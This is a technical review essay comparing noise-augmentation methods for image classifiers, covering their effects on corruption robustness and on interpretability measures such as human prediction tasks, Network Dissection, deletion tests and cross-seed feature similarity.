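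Nazaré and colleagues found that training with salt-and-pepper noise gave a higher average accuracy than training with Gaussian noise on all three datasets. On MNIST, the best salt-and-pepper network averaged 97.3%, the best Gaussian one 94.6% and the clean-trained one 93.1%. These averages were mostly over noisy and restored images, so they do not contradict Pearce and colleagues, who found lower accuracy with salt-and-pepper noise on digits.

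The average also favours salt-and-pepper training. The test included as many salt-and-pepper versions as Gaussian ones, but the salt-and-pepper noise was generally stronger, so networks not trained on it could lose more accuracy. The experiment also differs from ordinary noise augmentation, because the team added the noise before training, so each image kept the same noise in every epoch, and the noisy training sets contained no clean images. The team's tables do not separate accuracy on clean images from the rest, and the noise-trained networks' results on clean images appear only as colours in a heat map.

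### Training on one noise and failing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found much less transfer between noise types. They trained networks similar to ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs of 16 kinds of objects, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. One network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise and another on images with uniform noise, which adds a random value between −w and w to each pixel. Before adding either type of noise, they turned the photographs grey and cut their contrast to 30%.

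In the tests that included people, networks trained on a distortion classified images with that distortion far more accurately than people did. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. The researchers trained two more networks, one on every condition except uniform noise and the other on every condition except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight conditions they had trained on, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

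The reduced contrast may explain part of the failure. It puts every pixel of the photograph between 0.35 and 0.65, but salt-and-pepper noise sets pixels to exactly 0 or 1. A network could therefore learn to recognise the replaced pixels and ignore them. This would not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and it does not account for the equally poor transfer in the opposite direction.

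### Tuned Gaussian noise on photographs

Rusak and colleagues got much wider transfer from Gaussian noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 30 to 90 epochs, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the noise strengths they tried, σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-C.

The table compares this network with the original and with two networks trained on learned noise. A separate network, called a generator, produced this noise and adjusted it to cause as many errors as possible.

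| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Learned noise, independent pixels | Learned noise, local correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 36% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 43% | 41% |
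| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 49.4% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| The 12 other than noise | 42.3% | 47.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

Training with Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise, and the network did almost as well on it as on Gaussian noise. The training also improved accuracy on blur and compression, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 percentage points. About three-fifths of the ten-point average gain over all 15 corruptions came from the three kinds of noise, but the average gain of nearly five points on the other 12 is still substantial.

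Matching the training noise more closely to the test noise reduced this wider benefit. In another run, the team drew σ for each image from the five values that ImageNet-C uses, which range from 0.08 to 0.38. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 58% to 67%, but average accuracy on the 12 other corruptions fell from 47.1% to 45.2%.

Training with noise is also not necessarily the best choice for those 12 corruptions. AugMix, which combines several kinds of image edits in training, reached 50.4% accuracy on them and 77.5% on clean images. On the noise corruptions it reached about 40%, much lower than the network trained with noise.

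Rusak and colleagues found a similar benefit on digits. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 92.4% and clean accuracy from 99.1% to 99.3%. In the bilinear classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, strong noise slightly lowered clean accuracy. The results may differ because of the architecture, or because Rusak and colleagues kept half of the training images clean.

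### Learned noise with local correlation

The generator turns random Gaussian values into noise. It trains in alternation with the classifier, so the noise changes as the classifier becomes more robust to it. The classifier also continues to train on noise from earlier stages, since it otherwise becomes less accurate on those patterns. Omitting the earlier noise lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by about two percentage points.

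In the version with independent pixels, the generator calculates the noise at each pixel from the random values at that pixel alone. In the version with local correlation, it also uses the neighbouring values, so pixels within a 3 by 3 area can receive related noise. Rusak and colleagues added this version because snow and rain cover several neighbouring pixels. It was three points more accurate on snow, they think because the learned patterns look like snow.

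The two kinds of noise had different strengths. The total length of the noise was 135 for independent pixels, which matches Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 after clipping, but 70 for correlated noise. The team used a smaller value for correlated noise because correlation gives the generator more ways to fool the classifier. The correlated noise had about a quarter of the mean squared change, yet it led to nearly the same average accuracy.

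This is the most direct evidence here that training with correlated noise can work well on photographs. But the patterns are only three pixels wide, far smaller than the patches of typical Perlin noise, and the generator produced them specifically to cause errors. Random smooth patches might have a very different effect.

### Why the results disagree

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise. The difference is even larger than the noise settings indicate, because the photographs were also reduced to 30% of their original contrast. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.20, which at that contrast is equivalent to σ = 0.67 on a full-contrast photograph. The strongest setting, w = 0.9, is equivalent to σ = 1.7 before clipping, compared with σ = 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

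For salt-and-pepper noise, even the weakest non-zero setting, p = 0.1, corresponds to σ = 0.53 for a mid-grey pixel. At these strengths, the features an ordinary network uses may be almost useless. A network trained with the noise then has to learn features suited to that particular noise, and these may fail on other kinds. Milder noise leaves many ordinary features usable, so training only has to change how much the network relies on each.

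Clean images in training could also help, because they encourage the network to keep its ordinary features. Rusak and colleagues kept half of every batch clean, while Geirhos and colleagues' single-noise networks were trained only on grey, low-contrast images, even at the zero-noise setting. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the training of the two networks with eight conditions apparently included ordinary colour photographs as well, and they still failed on the noise left out of their training.

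The tests also differ in how well networks did without training on the noise. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 29% of ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian noise correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes, so training with noise built on an ability the network already had. In the test by Geirhos and colleagues, networks that had not trained on the noise were near chance.

Whether training starts from scratch or from an already trained network probably matters too. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with Gaussian noise than when they continued from a trained network. They made a similar comparison with an earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues, who trained Inception v3 from scratch with noise on every image, its strength drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. In that experiment, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%,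 but clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. Rusak and colleagues continued from a trained network and added noise with σ = 0.4 to half the images. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the noise.

These comparisons change several things at once, so they do not isolate the effect of each one. But they show that knowing only that a network was trained with noise is not enough to predict whether it will stay accurate under another corruption.

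### Why noise training can hurt in fog

The table shows a small loss of two percentage points on fog, but other studies found larger losses. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* attributes these larger losses to a bias towards low frequencies caused by training with Gaussian noise. The ridge formula for linear models gives an idea of the bias's size. Training keeps 99% of a weight at a low frequency where the image has 100 times the power of the noise, but only half at a high frequency where the two have equal power.

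Relying less on fine detail helps with noise, which hides it, and with blur, which removes it. But fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies, which the network now depends on. The researchers tested this explanation by putting a filter in front of a classifier. A filter that passed only low frequencies improved accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, just as noise training had done. A filter that passed only high frequencies lowered accuracy on everything, most of all on high-frequency corruptions.

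Fine detail can help networks classify images even when people can hardly see it. In another test, the team removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving images that looked almost blank. Networks trained and tested on these images still classified more than 50% of them correctly. This helps explain why noise training can reduce accuracy on clean images, because it discourages a network from using information that is reliable as long as the image is clean. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* describes the resulting loss as considerable, although Rusak and colleagues' tuned ResNet-50 lost very little.

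Training with white noise can protect against high-frequency corruptions, but training with smooth noise did not protect against fog in the Fourier analysis's CIFAR-10 experiment. The experiment used "fog noise", made by adding random waves whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the benchmark's fog. Training with it made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but accuracy on the actual fog images fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest.

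Fog noise has the same power spectrum as fog but changes the image differently. Fog lightens the whole image and reduces its contrast, while the random waves in fog noise lighten some areas and darken others. A network trained with fog noise may learn to rely on fine detail instead of broad shapes, and dense fog makes fine detail faint. This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers did not establish the cause of the failure.

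The fog noise experiment gives reason for caution about spatially correlated noise in general, since matching a corruption's spectrum does not guarantee better accuracy on it, and smooth noise can remove information that a classifier needs. It also shows that sensitivity to individual waves is an incomplete test of robustness. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding waves of many frequencies, together with other image edits, greatly reduced a network's sensitivity across all frequencies. This is encouraging, but the network trained with fog noise also became less sensitive to low-frequency waves and was still less accurate on foggy images.

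### Noise in patches

Another way to keep some of the training data clean is to add noise to only part of each image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* describes a method that adds Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square. This combines whole-image noise with Cutout, which replaces a random square with a uniform colour. In the paper's experiments, Cutout generally improved clean accuracy but did little for robustness to noise, while whole-image noise generally improved robustness to noise but not clean accuracy.

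The table shows their results. Here they divided each network's errors by those of an ordinary network rather than AlexNet's, so an mCE of 1 means no improvement. For both ImageNet networks, the reference is the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet, ordinary | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet, whole-image noise | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
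| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet, noise in patches | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, whole-image noise | 75.6% | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, noise in patches | 76.0% | 0.872 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200, ordinary | 78.6% | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200, whole-image noise | 78.7% | 0.795 | 0.881 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200, noise in patches | 78.7% | 0.736 | 0.818 |

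With the noise corruptions excluded, training with whole-image noise gave almost the same mCE as ordinary training. Patches of noise also helped with other corruptions, especially on CIFAR-10. Despite the paper's title, they sometimes reduced clean accuracy, by 0.4 percentage points for the ResNet-50.

The clean accuracies partly depend on how the team chose the settings. For each method, they picked the network that was most robust to Gaussian noise among those above a minimum clean accuracy. Weaker whole-image noise might have preserved more clean accuracy but given less protection.

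The whole-image method was also less effective than that of Rusak and colleagues, who kept half the images clean and tuned a single noise strength. Their ResNet-50 reached 47.1% accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise, compared with 43.7% for the ResNet-50 trained with patches. On fog, though, the patch-trained network did better, with 54% against 44%. The patches leave some fine detail and some broad shapes undisturbed in every image, so the network may still be able to use both.

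### Impulse noise in a study from 2026

The experiments above date from 2017 to 2022, and most used convolutional networks that are small by current standards. In *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026) tested both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They converted MNIST digits to pure black and white, trained on 750 images per digit and tested with increasing amounts of impulse noise. They compared training on clean images, training with 20% noise, and training with noise at the same level as in the test.

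After training on clean images, every classifier exceeded 96% accuracy on clean digits. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to chance once the noise level reached 15%. The transformer was more robust, but its accuracy dropped to about 69% at a noise level of 20% and 43% at 30%. Both networks improved when trained on noisy images. Even with matching noise in training and testing, the transformer reached only 58%, apparently at a noise level of 35%.

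The study mainly tested a preprocessing stage that simulates spiking neurons and astrocytes, cells that regulate the activity of neurons in the brain. It also found that training a convolutional network with this stage at one noise level prepared it for somewhat stronger noise. A version trained at a level of 20% stayed above 93% accuracy up to a level of 30%. At 35%, its accuracy fell to about 78%, compared with 91% for a version trained at that level.

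With the transformer, the preprocessing stage reduced the benefit of noise training. At a noise level of 35%, accuracy was about 88% after clean training and 90% after either kind of noisy training. The convolutional network with an ordinary smoothing filter in front of it also reached 88% at this level after training at 20% noise. A filter or preprocessing stage can thus provide some of the benefit of noise augmentation.

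Tsybina and colleagues do not claim that these results apply to colour photographs, and they describe their transformer as modest compared with those in practical use. The low accuracy of their standard networks also needs explaining. Nazaré and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST with salt-and-pepper noise on 40% of the pixels, and it classified 96.4% of equally noisy digits correctly. That network had eight times as many training images as Tsybina and colleagues' networks, and the images were greyscale instead of black and white.

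The noise levels may not be comparable either. Tsybina and colleagues call their noise salt-and-pepper but also write that it flips pixels. In a black-and-white image, flipping a pixel always changes it, while replacing it with black or white at random changes it only half the time. If they flipped pixels, their level of 35% would correspond to p = 0.7.

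## Measuring interpretability against accuracy

Accuracy has a standard definition, but interpretability has several measures. Some test whether people can predict how a hidden unit will respond. Others test whether the unit matches a named concept, whether a saliency map marks the pixels that affect the prediction, or whether the same features appear in every training run. A change in training can improve one of these measures and worsen another. The ranking of two kinds of noise can also depend on the noise strengths tested.

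### Drawing a trade-off curve

To draw a trade-off curve, a researcher trains classifiers with each kind of noise at several strengths. The researcher repeats each combination of noise type and strength, or setting, with several random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the training images, then plots each setting's average accuracy against its average interpretability score. One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting beats form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

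The numbers in this example are invented. Noises A and B have the same mean squared change at each strength, and the score is the percentage of a unit's responses that people predict correctly.

| Strength σ | Accuracy with A | Score with A | Accuracy with B | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 70 | 98.2% | 74 |
| 0.3 | 98.3% | 82 | 97.8% | 78 |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 86 | 96.5% | 79 |

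A at σ = 0.3 beats all three settings of B on both accuracy and interpretability, so the curve consists of A at 0.3 and 0.5. A researcher who tested only σ = 0.1 would wrongly conclude that B is better on both. Matching the strengths does not prevent this mistake, because A works best at a higher strength than B.

The two best accuracies, 98.3% and 98.2%, differ by ten images in a test set of 10,000. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n images is √(a(1 − a)/n), or about 0.13 percentage points here, so their order could be due to chance. If B at σ = 0.1 were really more accurate, it would join the curve as its least interpretable point. Differences between seeds add more uncertainty.

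The curves of interpretability against accuracy for two types of noise can cross, and then the better type depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. Robustness to corruptions, measured for example by the mean corruption error, needs a separate curve.

### Predicting a unit's response

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understand units in nine ImageNet classifiers by asking them to predict the units' responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

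For each network, 63 online workers who had passed quality checks judged 84 randomly chosen units, giving 30 answers per unit. Workers were right about 80% of the time with photographs as examples, and less often with synthetic examples from feature visualisation. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than an ordinary one with the synthetic examples, but photographs were still far more helpful for both networks.

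The scores depend heavily on the choice of test photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues first used photographs from the extremes of each unit's responses. For two of the networks, they repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply when people had been given photographs as examples of the unit's responses, and almost to chance when the examples were synthetic. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but they had little idea how it responds to other images. A comparison of noise types should therefore also include harder test images.

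Such a comparison would also be expensive. The study cost about $12,000, or roughly $400 for each group of 63 participants. Testing three kinds of noise at five strengths with three seeds would require 45 networks and cost about $18,000 at that rate. The researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of ten percentage points, and detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

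*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a more general formula for the usefulness of an explanation:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction matters when predictions are easy. If a digit classifier is 98% accurate, someone who always predicts that it will give the right answer is correct 98% of the time without seeing any explanation. A similar formula measures whether an explanation helps people fix a model's errors. In a test of this kind for the border speckles on MNIST, researchers could show people the classifier's weights and ask which of two stray marks will cause a mistake.

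### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task. Their program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements, to compare the two test images with the examples. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating test images, E⁺ and E⁻ the corresponding sets of examples, and s the average similarity between an image and a set. The program calculates:

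D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

probability of the correct choice = 1/(1 + e^(−D/α))

The constant α is 0.16, so D = 0.3 gives a probability of 0.87. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of test images. (The paper multiplies D by α instead of dividing. But D cannot exceed 4, so the score could then never exceed 0.65, and the researchers report averages of up to 0.99.)

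For individual units, the automated scores correlated at 0.80 with the human ones. The researchers estimate that random variation in the human answers limits this correlation to about 0.82. They also used the program to pick units in two networks that it predicted would be very easy or very hard, then tested those units on people, and the human scores confirmed the predictions.

The team used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. The same pattern appeared within a single training run, in which a ResNet-50's score peaked at about 0.93 after the first of 100 epochs, then fell as its accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones.

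Heavy noise augmentation can slow learning, so after the same number of epochs, a noise-trained classifier may score higher on interpretability merely because it is at an earlier stage of training. Comparing it with a classifier trained without noise and stopped early at the same accuracy would test this. If the two have similar scores, the noise has improved interpretability no more than shorter training would have.

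A high automated score doesn't show that a unit has learned anything useful for classification. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour, which makes images easy to match.

### Matching units with labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests whether a unit responds to something that already has a name. It uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each unit, the program marks the places where the response is in the unit's top 0.5%, then compares them with the outlines:

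overlap = number of pixels in both areas / number of pixels in at least one

Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, 50 of which lie inside dogs that cover 400 pixels in total. The overlap is 50/450, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04, so this unit would count as a dog detector even though half of the pixels it marks lie outside the dogs.

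The method can also miss interpretable units. If a unit responds to a pattern that is easy to describe but not on the method's list of labelled concepts, the method does not count it as interpretable. To use the method on MNIST, someone would first have to outline and label strokes, loops and corners in many digits.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

A saliency map is faithful if it marks the pixels that the classifier actually uses. Deletion tests, like the one by Karkehabadi and colleagues, remove the marked pixels, and a faster fall in accuracy counts as a sign of a more faithful map. But images with missing pixels may look unlike anything in the training set, and the classifier may fail for that reason alone.

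Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, addresses this problem. The researcher removes a saliency map's highlighted pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. However, the new network may use different pixels from the original classifier. If two pixels always have the same value, for example, removing one loses no information, so accuracy would not fall. A map that correctly marks the only pixel the original classifier used would then seem unfaithful.

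Deletion test results are also hard to compare between noise-trained and ordinary classifiers. Blacking out pixels resembles impulse noise, so a classifier trained with impulse noise may stay accurate when pixels are deleted, no matter which ones its map highlights.

Comparing saliency maps by removing highlighted pixels requires also measuring the effect of removing random ones. Suppose that removing the 100 most highlighted pixels lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points for an ordinary classifier and 18 for a noise-trained one, while removing 100 random pixels lowers it by 28 and 3 points. The highlighting then accounts for only 10 points in the ordinary classifier and 15 in the noise-trained one, although the ordinary classifier's map seems better from the first pair of figures alone.

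Bhusal and colleagues tested plain gradients and integrated gradients with ROAD, a deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours and requires no retraining. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. Higher values in the table mean greater faithfulness.

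| Dataset and training | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 0.13 | 0.40 |

On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training made the plain gradients much sparser but not more faithful. On every dataset, switching to integrated gradients changed the result more than adversarial training did. Researchers who change the training and the explanation method together could therefore easily attribute an improvement to the training when it came from the method.

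### Comparing features across training runs

If a feature depends on the random starting weights, an explanation of one trained network may not apply to the next. Researchers can test this, as Pearce and colleagues did for digit classifiers, with the cosine similarity between matching features from different runs:

similarity = |v · w| / (‖v‖‖w‖)

Here v and w are the two patterns and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The absolute value removes differences in sign, which have no meaning for the eigenvectors of a bilinear classifier.

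A feature can be stable across random seeds and still be a bad one. The speckles in the border weights come from a few odd images in MNIST, and every network trained on MNIST is trained on those images, so the same speckles could appear with every seed.

Smooth patterns also resemble each other more by chance. Two unrelated patterns of n independent, normally distributed values have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√n, which is 0.04 for 784 separate pixels and 0.25 for sixteen uniform blocks. Noise that makes features smoother can thus raise their similarity without making training more consistent, so researchers need to compare the measured similarity with that of equally smooth random patterns.

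*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a similar problem in language models. A new method of analysis gave higher interpretability scores than an older one, but it also gave higher scores to randomly generated matrices. Without the comparison with random matrices, the improvement would have seemed much larger than it was.

### Why sparsity and resemblance are only proxies

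Sparse features involve fewer pixels or respond to fewer images, but this does not reliably make them easier to understand. Even a single border pixel gets the best possible (L1/L2)² score. Zimmermann and colleagues compared their human scores with two measures of sparse activation: the share of positions in an image where a unit was off and the share of images in which it was off everywhere. Neither was a useful guide to how well people could predict a unit's responses.

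A saliency map that resembles the image can mislead even more. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed its saliency maps. A map that explains what the network had learned should then change completely. Plain gradients did change, but maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely did. Those maps mostly showed edges in the image, as they would for almost any network.

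Some saliency maps multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. On MNIST, the product is always zero on a digit's black background, so the map shows the digit's outline even if the classifier's weights are random.

Passing the sanity check does not prove that an explanation is correct, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people. The gradient similarity score of Srinivas and colleagues has a related limit. It measures how closely a gradient resembles the output of a generative model, not whether anyone can use the gradient to predict what the classifier will do.

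### Noise and the number of possible explanations

One experiment on very small networks shows how much the result can depend on what researchers count. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, so the researchers could search it almost exhaustively.

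The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they counted the interpretations, which are the ways to assign each unit a logic gate consistent with its activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, listing the formulas for a gate and checking which ones matched the network's internal steps.

The team repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise added to the training inputs. They write the noise as N(0, 0.1), which could mean a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.32. The table gives averages for each network.

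| What they counted | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Valid circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Matching formulas | 2.70 | 2.56 |

Noise made the networks easier to explain when measured by the number of candidate circuits, which fell, but harder when measured by the number of interpretations, which rose. The small change in the number of matching formulas was not statistically significant.

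Méloux and colleagues do not explain why the counts moved in opposite directions. One possibility is that noise spread the computation over more of the network. They note that the number of interpretations grows exponentially with the size of a circuit, so larger circuits would have many more. Their search also seems to have skipped circuits that included 70% or more of the network, which would lower the circuit count if circuits became larger. (The main text of the paper says that the basic networks were trained with noise, but the appendix that reports this comparison says they were not. The table follows the appendix.)

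The experiment used no images, so it provides little evidence about which noise to use for an image classifier. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each one lets people predict and control the network. But 285,000 candidates are a serious problem if the aim is to find the one true mechanism.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and Perlin noise would match the mean squared change each makes to the images, measured after any clipping, at several strengths. Each type of noise should get the same number of settings and seeds, because a type with more attempts has more chances of a lucky result. The networks also need the same architecture and number of training updates. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in wider layers tended to be more interpretable, so a difference in width could affect the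 ranking.

The researcher should choose the best noise strength using images held back from training, then measure accuracy once on separate test images. Likewise, if one group of raters helps to choose the strength, a different group should provide the final interpretability score. Otherwise, the chosen strength will tend to look better than it is, because the researcher will have chosen it partly because of chance errors in its favour.

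Raters should not know which classifier produced a picture. In their survey of students, Bhusal and colleagues hid this information and showed the pictures in random order. Raters may still guess from the smoothness of a picture, which is one reason to ask them for predictions as well as opinions. To check whether raters interpret features in the same way, researchers can use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

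If two raters agree on 80% of features and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. Raters who agree can still be wrong, since the same digit-like picture may mislead them all.

The classifiers should also be compared on the same images. For their numerical measures, Bhusal and colleagues used 1,000 test images that every compared network classified correctly. This prevents a network's mistakes from making its saliency maps look worse, but it excludes the difficult images for which people may most need an explanation.

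Finally, the explanation method should not use the same noise as the training. SmoothGrad, for example, could favour a classifier trained with Gaussian noise. The reference image in integrated gradients can also affect the comparison. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers always report this choice, and note that many programs use an image of all zeros, which on MNIST is black. A black border pixel in the digit image matches this reference, so its value in the map is exactly zero, however large its weight. The border speckles would therefore be missing from every classifier's map, and noise augmentation would seem to have no effect on them.
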